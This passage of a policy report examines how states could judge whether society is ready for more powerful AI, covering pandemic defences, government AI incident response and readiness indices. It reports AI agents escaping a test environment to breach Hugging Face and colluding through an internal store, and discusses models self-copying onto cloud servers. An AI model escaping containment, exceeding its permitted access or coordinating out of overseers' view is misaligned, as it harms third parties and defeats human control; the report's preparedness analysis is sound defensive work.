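Suppose a country has 10 million essential workers and wants to protect each of them for 100 shifts. With one disposable respirator per shift, it would need a billion. It would need only 10 million reusable ones, plus spare filters, and each worker could keep one at home. A government could probably buy that many within a year or two. To check that they would reach people in time, inspectors could pick towns at random and ask officials to equip every essential worker within two days.

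Cleaner indoor air protects everyone in a building, including people who refuse to wear masks. Better ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in the air. These measures help much less against diseases that spread through touch, food or water. Portable filters could reach hospitals and care homes within months, but refitting most public buildings could take a decade.

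Engineers can already test buildings against a standard that ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published in 2023 for how much clean air a building should supply during an outbreak. Compliance is voluntary unless a government or building owner requires it. Inspectors could measure the air in a random sample of schools and hospitals. This would be more informative than checking purchase records, which don't show whether staff keep the filters switched on.

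### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries backed the "100 Days Mission", which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. This is an ambitious target. For Covid-19, the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

Responses can be faster when researchers have done most of the work beforehand. In early 2025, Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because scientists had already developed the vaccine and stored doses. This is progress towards the goal, but it doesn't show that anyone could develop a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus in 100 days.

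How much the wait matters depends on how well the other defences slow the disease. The table shows an invented example that starts with 100 new infections a week when officials discover the outbreak. Each infected person infects two others a week later unless something reduces the spread.

| Reduction in spread | Weekly infections after 14 weeks (about 100 days) | Weekly infections after 47 weeks (about 326 days) |
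|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | More than everyone on Earth |
| 25% | 29,000 | More than everyone on Earth |
| 45% | 380 | 8,800 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |

A real outbreak would slow down before reaching the table's largest numbers, as people became immune or changed their behaviour. But the table still shows that a quick vaccine cannot replace masks and clean air, because an unchecked outbreak would be enormous by day 100. If those measures cut the spread nearly in half, even a vaccine that takes 47 weeks could arrive while the outbreak is small. People would also wait longer for a vaccine than the table suggests, because making and giving enough doses takes time.

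Antivirals that work against many viruses could help sooner, because governments could stockpile them before an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues list developing them among the measures that could reduce biological risk, whether or not AI is involved. But such a drug usually takes years to develop and test, and a new virus might resist it.

### What would count as a pass?

The building times in this table are rough estimates, and the pass marks are invented.

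| Defence | Time to build | Example of a pass | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Months for software, 2–3 years for laws | Every supplier catches at least 95% of test orders | Pathogens from other sources |
| Early detection | 1–3 years | Laboratories report an unfamiliar sample within 7 days | Outbreaks in countries without such laboratories |
| Respirators | 1–2 years | Every essential worker has one within 2 days | Poor fit, or people who do not wear them |
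| Clean indoor air | Months for hospitals, 10 years for most buildings | 90% of sampled rooms meet the standard | Infections at home or through touch |
| Vaccines and treatments | 5 years or more | A drill produces doses ready for a trial within 60 days | Safety problems that only a trial would reveal |

A vaccine drill would use a harmless virus that laboratories had not worked on before. It would involve factories and regulators as well as scientists, since any of them could cause a delay. Broad scores such as the Global Health Security Index cannot replace such drills.

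### Does biology favour the attacker?

Bengio and colleagues cite one study, published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One possible reason is that an attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for many. Another is that a pathogen spreads without further effort, while people must make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a software company can copy a patch millions of times at almost no cost.

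AI may speed up some parts of attack and defence more than others. It can give an attacker knowledge that used to take years of training, and it can help scientists design a vaccine. But the scientists still have to test the vaccine on people and wait to see whether it is safe, which a better model can shorten only a little. Attackers also face work that a chatbot can't do for them, and some experts think that getting equipment and materials and carrying out difficult procedures are still major obstacles for novices.

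Attackers' advantage in biology may not last. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who accepts that attack and defence are unequal in this field but thinks new technology could shift the balance towards defence. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends steering research so protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. A gate could support this by letting vetted vaccine researchers use a new model before the public can.

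The larger problem for a gate is how long defences take to put in place. In the earlier example, defenders had a buffer of seven to ten months. In the United States, about 29 months will have passed between the order to replace the screening rules and the end of the phase-in period, and the new rules still won't cover everyone. States that wait for every defence in the table could hold back AI for a decade, but most of these defences will be unfinished if states wait only six months.

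The states could divide the requirements between gates. They might require legal screening and respirators for hospital staff before the first gate, a successful detection drill by laboratories before the second, and clean air in hospitals and a vaccine drill before the third. This would keep pressure on governments without stopping AI until every school has new air filters. But a society that has met only the first set of conditions is only partly protected. If tests show that a model would greatly increase biological risk now, a promise of cleaner air in three years would not justify releasing it.

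In that case, the developer could also change the model. Bengio and colleagues mention blocking dangerous requests and removing data about pathogens from the model's training. Removing the data may be better for an open-weight model, because its users can switch off a block.

A gate for frontier models would also miss many specialised AI tools for biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the tools are open, so they would remain available even if the next general-purpose model were held back. Holding it back could still make them harder for novices to use, because general-purpose models can now operate specialised tools from plain-language instructions. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports another idea from RAND, letting legitimate scientists use the most dangerous biological data while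 restricting access for others, and warns that restrictions could slow science.

### Defences that work whatever AI does

Hospital air filters, respirators and metagenomic sequencing help against a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a criminal using an AI model, so they are worth having even if AI adds little to biological risk. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, regards DNA screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in any pandemic.

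General defences also suit a readiness criterion because the standards they must meet change less often. The states would have to retest screening software after each advance in protein design, but a room that has enough clean air today will still have enough when the next model comes out.

AI could still affect how much protection is enough. If each infected person would infect two others, society has to cut the spread by half to stop an outbreak from growing. If the virus is more contagious and each person would infect four others, society has to cut the spread by three-quarters. In general, the cut has to be at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. Several outbreaks at once could also use up a stockpile that was large enough for one.

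If these defences are worthwhile anyway, governments don't need a gate as a reason to build them. Covid-19 gave them a much stronger reason, and a gate might add little except delay for AI. But general defences avoid part of the timing problem, because governments can buy respirators or clean the air in hospitals without a clear forecast of what the next model can do. States could set these conditions several gates ahead, which would give builders years to meet them, rather than the few months an adaptation buffer allows.

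## How would one tell that governments can handle a serious AI incident?

Stockpiled respirators, backup power for hospitals and shutdown switches for data centres all depend on someone in government finding out what is happening, having the legal power to act and knowing whom to call. Checking whether officials could cope with an emergency involving AI is harder than counting respirators, because no government has much experience of such emergencies.

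### From the first alarm to recovery

Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's computers onto a cloud company's servers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scenario to show that a government can work out what it would need to respond without knowing how likely the event is. The response would have five stages.

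| Stage | What happens in the example | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the model running on the cloud company's servers | Technical staff who can confirm that the alarm is real |
| Report | The developer or the cloud company tells the government | A legal duty to report, and a named agency that answers at any hour |
| Attribute | Investigators work out which model it is and whether a person is directing it | AI experts, and the power to demand a company's logs |
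| Contain | The cloud company switches off the servers | The power to order a shutdown within hours, and contacts abroad if the servers are there |
| Recover | Officials restore damaged services and find out what went wrong | Emergency funds, repair crews and investigators |

The stages overlap in practice. An agency may have to cut off a server before it knows whose model is running there, so the law must let it act on incomplete evidence.

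Gruetzemacher uses a similar sequence, which follows the standard American guide to handling computer security incidents. He adds a step between containment and recovery, in which responders remove the cause before lifting any restrictions. An AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies on other devices, and reconnecting the network would then restart the incident.

He also distinguishes hostile systems from accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to step in. Such an accident may end as soon as the agents are disconnected. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, and he thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. A hostile system adapts to what responders do, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures,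 which would need approval at the national security level.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. OpenAI did not intend the attack and attributes it to the models' attempts to solve the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

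*OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (Geo News, 2026) reports when the two companies made their first public statements, and *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covers OpenAI's full report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
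| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 46 |

Hugging Face told the public within three days of the end of the attack. Attribution took longer, even though the agents had started out on OpenAI's own computers. The case was unusually easy to attribute, because the company responsible had the logs and was willing to admit what they showed. A criminal group would not announce its part in an attack, so a government shouldn't expect to identify one within ten days.

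There had been earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used an internal software store to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company apparently had the means to notice the attack in time but was not using them on these tests. It now plans to strengthen its incident response and run it centrally.

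All the dates in the table concern companies and research organisations. They show that a developer can trace an attack to its own models in nine days, but not whether any government could have discovered the attack if both companies had kept quiet, or could have forced OpenAI to stop the agents.

### Who has to be told, and when?

A government can learn of an incident long after it happens. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, but the government was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. With the same delay after 11 July, the Hugging Face attack would have stayed secret until 3 October, more than five weeks after METR and Redwood Research published their findings.

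The 84-day total doesn't show how long it took to discover the access and how long to report it. Australia needs better monitoring if discovery took 82 of those days, but a stricter duty to report if somebody noticed after two days and kept quiet for the rest. The first case would comply with a law that requires notice within 72 hours of discovery, despite the long delay. Inspectors should therefore record when each incident began, when someone discovered it and when the responsible agency heard about it.

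Late notice also leaves defenders elsewhere less time to prepare. If an incident is the first sign of a new capability, and open-weight models catch up in four months, a government that hears about the incident after 84 days has lost more than two-thirds of its preparation time.

California's incident-reporting duty took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also signed a European code of practice that commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws rest on the assumption that the recipient can trace the cause, contain the harm and repair the damage. An agency with no power to switch anything off can do little with a report except pass it on.

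### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them according to likelihood and severity. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but plans built around it did not account for people who spread Covid-19 without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues expect the same problem with AI, because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when.

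They propose capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security that doesn't depend on how likely each emergency is. Planners list many different emergencies and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each. An ability that helps in most of them is worth having whichever one happens. In August 2026, the team published a small pilot of the method.

It covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, the team asked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario for every combination of answers. The questions for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. For loss of control, they are whether only a few people have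 the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

Three such questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers, or 32 across the four classes. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fit the same combination, the team preferred the most severe one.

The three questions are meant to stop planners from choosing only the emergencies they already worry about. Of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The questions make the team's choices visible to anyone who would have chosen differently, but they don't remove such bias.

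Each capability in the pilot combines an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, together mean cutting off a model from the places where people use it. The team listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. Raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates (they have nothing to do with the gates at which states approve a higher limit):

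- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared it specially?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored two things from one to three: how much the capability would change the outcome, and how much harm using it would do to others. In the example of the escaped model, the response would probably fail without an order to switch off the cloud servers, and a government with no legal power over the cloud company couldn't give that order in time. The order might get the top score of three for effectiveness, and two for harm to others because other customers would lose their servers too. (These ratings are invented.) The pilot keeps the two scores separate so that a very effective but very damaging measure doesn't look the same as a harmless one that achieves little.

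### What the pilot found

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios. The gap between what each class of threat requires and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible, because health ministries and cybersecurity agencies already exist, while hardly any official has the job of dealing with an AI system that has escaped.

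Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries help in most emergencies, and they ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios and cutting off a model's deployment in 32%. Four kinds of containment, aimed at compute, models, deployment and infrastructure, were needed only in the scenarios that threaten human existence.

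Mengesha and colleagues call their set of assessments "arguably underpowered and limited" and describe the results as illustrative. Only 13 of the 65 capabilities were rated, each at most twice. Ratings of how well something would work are informed guesses when no state has ever tried it. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so replacing one could noticeably change the results for the worst cases. The result of 12 out of 13 also doesn't show that a government needs 60 of the 65 capabilities.

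A full version would require several experts to assess each of 1,820 pairs (65 capabilities in 28 scenarios) on several questions. The method would show which capabilities governments need, but finding out whether a particular government has them would require a separate audit.

The finding about loss of control matters for readiness criteria even if the true number is well below 12. Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, and each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 99% each, it rises to 89%. Real failures are not independent, since a well-run agency tends to do most things well, and a step that goes wrong may cause only a delay. But the calculation shows how a government could look well prepared on every item of a checklist and still probably fail.

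The states with the compute cap made this mistake. Their governments completed 90% of the steps in an emergency drill on time, above the required 80%. If the missing 10% included the order to switch off the servers, the model would still be running at the end of the drill. The states should judge the drill by whether the governments contained the incident, and use the share of completed steps only to find out what went wrong.

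### How ready are governments now?

Britain has one of the more thorough systems for testing its preparedness. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and compared each with what officials would need in a reasonable worst case. For the first time, a dedicated group also "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for weaknesses in it as an opponent would.

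The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't see how many of the 23 capabilities were good enough. The Cabinet Office says only that the government is dealing with the "systemic findings". More may come out about Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, because the government aims to finish a report on it in winter 2026. The government also plans to have independent panels examine its preparations for the most serious emergencies, and tested the idea in December 2025.

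This evidence may show little about AI. The Cabinet Office lists AI among Britain's longer-term challenges, alongside geopolitical instability and weak supply chains. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this leaves the National Capabilities Assessment as the government's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. One department normally takes the lead on each risk, but they found none responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis.

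In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged efforts to build resilience to AI around the world to be "uneven and largely untested". They consider procedures for responding to cyber incidents relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content much less so. Lack of funding is part of the explanation, since resilience benefits everyone a little and no single company or agency has a strong reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to several causes, only one of which is technical work on resilience.

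More than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached similar conclusions in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough.

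The Singapore Consensus names several gaps that affect government response. New kinds of incident are hard to prepare for, and organisations have not fully adopted known methods of incident response. Tools for monitoring AI agents mostly work inside individual companies' systems, so an agent is hard to follow from one system to another. There is also no outside oversight of internal use, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

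To help close these gaps, the contributors recommend shared systems for reporting incidents. Competing aircraft manufacturers already pool accident data because each gains from knowing why another's aircraft crashed. AI companies have a similar interest, but a detailed report of a new attack method could also help attackers. Such reports might therefore have to go first to a small group of agencies and affected companies.

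### What could a gate require?

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that each government choose a lead institution for every class of AI crisis and check that the institution has working contacts with AI companies, regulators and allied countries. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, although they needed them already in place. Choosing a lead institution is the cheapest requirement and costs almost nothing, so states could demand it before the first gate.

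Other criteria could follow the five stages, with a further one for learning from what happened. The pass marks here are invented.

| Stage | Example of a pass | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The lead agency finds a staged incident within 24 hours | Incidents inside companies that it cannot inspect |
| Report | The agency hears within 3 days of discovery and 14 days of the event | Incidents that nobody discovers |
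| Attribute | Investigators identify the model and its operator within 5 days | Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers |
| Contain | Servers at home and in two other countries stop within 6 hours of an order | Copies on servers that nobody knows about |
| Recover | Essential services return within 24 hours, after a search for hidden copies | Damage that appears later |
| Learn | Independent investigators publish a report within 60 days | Causes that a company or government keeps secret |

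The two incidents show that whether a response meets a time limit can depend on when counting starts. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, which would fail the third criterion, but four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, which would pass. The independent reports appeared after 46 days, within the 60-day limit. The Medicare case would miss the 14-day limit by 70 days, regardless of who was at fault. For a government, counting from the start of an incident is better, because harm can build up before anyone discovers it.

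Drills should come without warning and should not repeat a scenario that officials have rehearsed. On the morning of a drill, inspectors could pick one of the pilot's eight combinations for cyberattacks at random. A government that had prepared only for criminals might then face an accident at a respected company, where it would need different legal powers. States could use the same set of scenarios, because it describes threats and contains no secret intelligence. The results would be harder to share, since they would show an enemy where each country is weak.

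Drills also can't show whether an official would order a real shutdown, because a pretend one doesn't cost any company money or leave anyone without electricity. In a real emergency, a minister with the power to switch off a large data centre may still wait another day for better evidence. A partial safeguard would be to write down beforehand what evidence is enough and let the head of the lead agency order a short shutdown without asking the minister. Inspectors could check that such a rule exists and that the cloud companies know about it, but only a real incident would show whether anyone is willing to use it.

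## Can readiness be measured well enough to decide on?

States deciding whether to allow more powerful AI models need a yes or no answer, but checks on hospitals, DNA makers and emergency agencies would produce dozens of results. Researchers who compare countries often deal with this problem by combining many indicators into a single score, called a composite index. One such index rated countries' readiness for a pandemic shortly before Covid-19, so researchers could later compare its scores with what happened.

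### From a concept to a score

To build an index, researchers first define what they want to know, such as whether hospitals could keep treating patients during a cyberattack. They can't observe that before an attack, so they choose proxies, which are things they can measure that probably go along with it, such as the share of hospitals with offline backups and the number of days hospitals take to install a patch. They then convert each proxy to a common scale, usually from 0 to 100, decide how much weight to give each one, and combine the results.

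The choice of scale can change whether defenders appear ready. Suppose hospitals take 14 days to install a patch. On a scale where 60 days scores 0 and immediate installation scores 100, they get 77. If 30 days scores 0, the same hospitals get 53. The right scale depends on how quickly attackers work, which can change with every new model.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Milan Gandhi and three co-authors, applies this method to AI. It covers two kinds of danger and sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The table shows its main indicators.

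| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds; infant mortality; crowding and travel; terrorist groups; access to dangerous materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of cybersecurity professionals; patch installation | Emergency plans and services; disease monitoring; stockpiles of medicines; specialists and trained responders |
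| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; software designed to be secure; standards for critical infrastructure; public knowledge of AI and cybersecurity | Long-term planning; screening of synthetic DNA orders; sharing of information about threats; prepared citizens |

Both dangers share some vulnerability indicators, including poverty, the government's ability to raise taxes and control its territory, and how democratic and peaceful the country is.

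The categories can overlap. Hospital beds count under vulnerability, but they also help a country cope after an attack. An index that included them in both categories would double their weight without anyone having decided to do so. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all. This would separate vulnerability more cleanly from the ability to cope, but they thought it would be too hard to measure.

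They also left out loss of control over AI systems, because nobody has yet defined that risk well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could therefore do well on every indicator and still be unprepared for an escaped model. The capability-based planning pilot found the largest gap for this kind of emergency.

### A trial on Australia

Gandhi and his co-authors tried the framework on Australia using public data. They did not attempt a total score, and they had trouble interpreting the separate results because they had no baseline for adequate resilience. Many of their sources were country rankings. For example, Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity, but a health system ranked fifth could still be overwhelmed by a deliberate outbreak.

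Different proxies for the same thing also gave conflicting results. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of research that could be misused, although the same source found that it did not require sellers to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. A criterion based on ranks would have passed Australia in an area where it lacked one of the main defences.

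The widest gap was in cybersecurity. In 2024, the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, put Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them. Both results can be right, because the index mostly measures whether a country has commitments such as laws, strategies and response teams, and a country can have a strategy that its officials don't follow.

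The trial team found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail below the overall scores, so they could not trace such differences further. In biology, the Global Health Security Index publishes its underlying indicators, which is how the team learned about the missing DNA screening.

### What happened to the best-prepared country?

The Global Health Security Index first appeared in late 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index covered 195 countries with 140 questions in six categories, including prevention, detection and response. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average country scored about 40.

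The first comparisons with countries' performance against Covid-19 suggested that the index was misleading. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 OECD countries on their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. Countries that placed higher on the index tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, did best.

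That ranking had serious weaknesses. It gave cases and tests the same weight as deaths, so a country that tested widely scored better on tests but worse on cases because it found more infections. Abbey and colleagues also list a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible if each recorded infection can lead to only one recovery. May 2020 was also too early to judge how countries would do over the whole pandemic.

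Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, first tested the index against how soon each country found its first case, which is closer to what it was meant to measure. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had found cases brought from China. The expected number of infected air travellers explained most of the differences in timing, while the index explained very little. For deaths up to 1 July, each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, but the index score was not a significant predictor.

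The result also depended on the date. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in spring 2020, higher index scores in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom were associated with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

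### Counting the dead properly

Countries with good laboratories and death records report more of their Covid-19 deaths, which makes them look worse than countries that miss most of theirs. Ledesma et al. (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely. Rich countries also tend to score well on preparedness and to have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of Covid-19.

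Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal years. This reduces the effect of missed diagnoses. To allow for age, they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ expected Covid-19 deaths,

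where the expected deaths are those the country would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 excess deaths. In the older one, American rates would have produced 20,000 deaths, so its ratio is 0.5. In the younger one, they would have produced 5,000, so its ratio is 2 and it has done four times worse, although the death tolls are equal.

Before the adjustment for age, countries with higher index scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths, though the link was weak enough to be chance. After the adjustment, they tended to have lower mortality ratios, with a correlation of −0.39. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted world average ratio was 1.79.

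They then repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and *The Economist*, and found no link with either set. In countries with low index scores, the estimates in the main analysis were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too much on officially reported deaths. That is plausible, but nobody can settle the question without better records. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, the source of the main estimates, covered 191 countries and territories but had death reports for only 74, and used a statistical model where data were missing. The WHO's estimates are also very uncertain. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million deaths for India.

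Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo co-wrote both the study and the 2021 edition of the index. The study's main analysis used that edition, which came out after the pandemic had begun. A fair test of prediction needs scores from before the pandemic, but using the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.

### Prediction or a measure of good government?

Even if the favourable result is right, it would be a poor basis for decisions about individual countries. If scores and mortality ratios both follow bell-shaped curves, a correlation of −0.39 means that a country in the top half of the index has about a 63% chance of being in the better half for deaths, compared with 50% by chance alone. The United States still came first on the 2021 index, but its mortality ratio was the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries.

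The index's score for government effectiveness, which covers how well a government makes and carries out policy, predicted the mortality ratio better than the whole index did, with a correlation of −0.60. On the same assumption, it would put a country in the correct half about 70% of the time. The score for exercising response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. That score mainly reflects whether a country holds and reviews exercises, not how well its officials perform in them, so the weak correlation doesn't show that drills are useless.

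*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, suggests why government effectiveness stands out. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make a real link harder to detect, so this doesn't rule one out. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may be better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting which of several similar countries will do best.

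A briefing from the New Zealand research group PHCC reports that index scores strongly predicted mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with mortality on islands. Islands could delay the virus by closing their borders, which counts for little in a score based largely on laboratories, plans and hospitals.

None of these comparisons shows whether a country becomes safer when it raises its score, which is what anyone using the score as a gate would need to know. If the index mostly reflects wealth and good government, a health ministry could gain ten points by writing new plans without the country faring any better in the next pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues do point out that the index was intended as an inventory of resources and plans, not as a forecast of how countries would respond.

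### Passing on average and failing on biology

Suppose the states with the compute cap agree to score cyber defences, biological defences and government response from 0 to 100, and set the pass mark at 70. In this invented example, Country A scores 90, 50 and 85, and Country B scores 72, 71 and 73.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 75, passes | 72, passes |
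| Half the weight on cyber defences | 78.75, passes | 72, passes |
| Half the weight on biological defences | 68.75, fails | 71.75, passes |
| Geometric mean | 72.6, passes | 72.0, passes |
| Lowest of the three | 50, fails | 71, passes |

On a simple average, A looks better prepared than B, even though its biological defences are weak. A passes until biology gets about 47% of the weight, if the other two areas share the rest equally. Officials who want A to pass could therefore argue for giving biology 40%, which might sound generous, and still get their way. To prevent this, the states would have to agree on the weights before anyone knew the scores.

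The geometric mean of the three scores is the cube root of their product. Index makers sometimes use it because it is lower than a simple average when scores are uneven. Here the difference is too small to make A fail. If A's biological score were 40, the geometric mean would fall to 67 and A would fail, while the simple average would still be almost 72.

Nobody has a good way to derive the correct weights. Gandhi and colleagues say the relative importance of indicators is hard to determine, particularly with little data on past shocks. Weights chosen for another purpose can also be wrong for AI. In the prevention category of the 2019 health index, immunisation had the highest weight of the six indicators, 19.5%. The lowest, 14.4%, was for oversight of research that could be misused, the heading under which the Australian trial found the missing DNA screening. This weighting may be sensible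 for measles, but not for assessing readiness for a model that helps people design pathogens.

Taking the lowest score avoids having to choose weights, but it is more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a country is good enough in all three areas, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the country passes all three tests only 73% of the time. The states could let it repeat any test it fails, which would raise its chance of passing to 97%. But a country that isn't good enough in one area, and has a 10% chance of passing that test by luck, would have a 19% chance with two attempts.

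### What can a test add?

Performance tests, such as timing repairs at hospitals or placing test orders with DNA makers, show what a country can do on a particular day. They cost more than an index compiled from published figures, which describes what the country has, but their error rates are known.

Suppose the rule requires at least 90% of hospitals to restore essential services within a day. If inspectors test 29 hospitals at random and all of them succeed, the states can be 95% confident that the true share is above 90%. Requiring a perfect result protects the states against wrong approvals but produces many wrong refusals. A country where 95% of hospitals could recover in time would pass only about 23% of the time.

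A larger sample makes both errors less likely. With 300 hospitals and up to 20 failures allowed, a country where exactly 90% of hospitals can recover would pass about 3% of the time, and one where 95% can recover would pass about 92% of the time. But the result applies only to the kind of failure that inspectors tested. Hospitals that recover from a staged server failure may not recover when an attacker has also destroyed their backups.

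A red team, playing the attacker, can look for such combinations. If it gets in, it has found a weakness that the owner can repair, but a failed attempt may mean either that the defences are good or that the team lacked time or skill. When the test is used to help decide whether to release a new model, the red team should have access to that model. The team's success rate could then help set a pass mark that doesn't depend on how other countries did.

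A country has only one national government to test, so large samples are impossible for many of the abilities that matter most. A government that fails half the time would still have a one in eight chance of containing three staged incidents in a row, so three successes are weak evidence that it is dependable. Inspectors can test smaller parts more often, such as whether the duty officer answers at night. These tests give better evidence about each part, but less about whether the parts work together.

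### Gaming, self-reports, old data and secrecy

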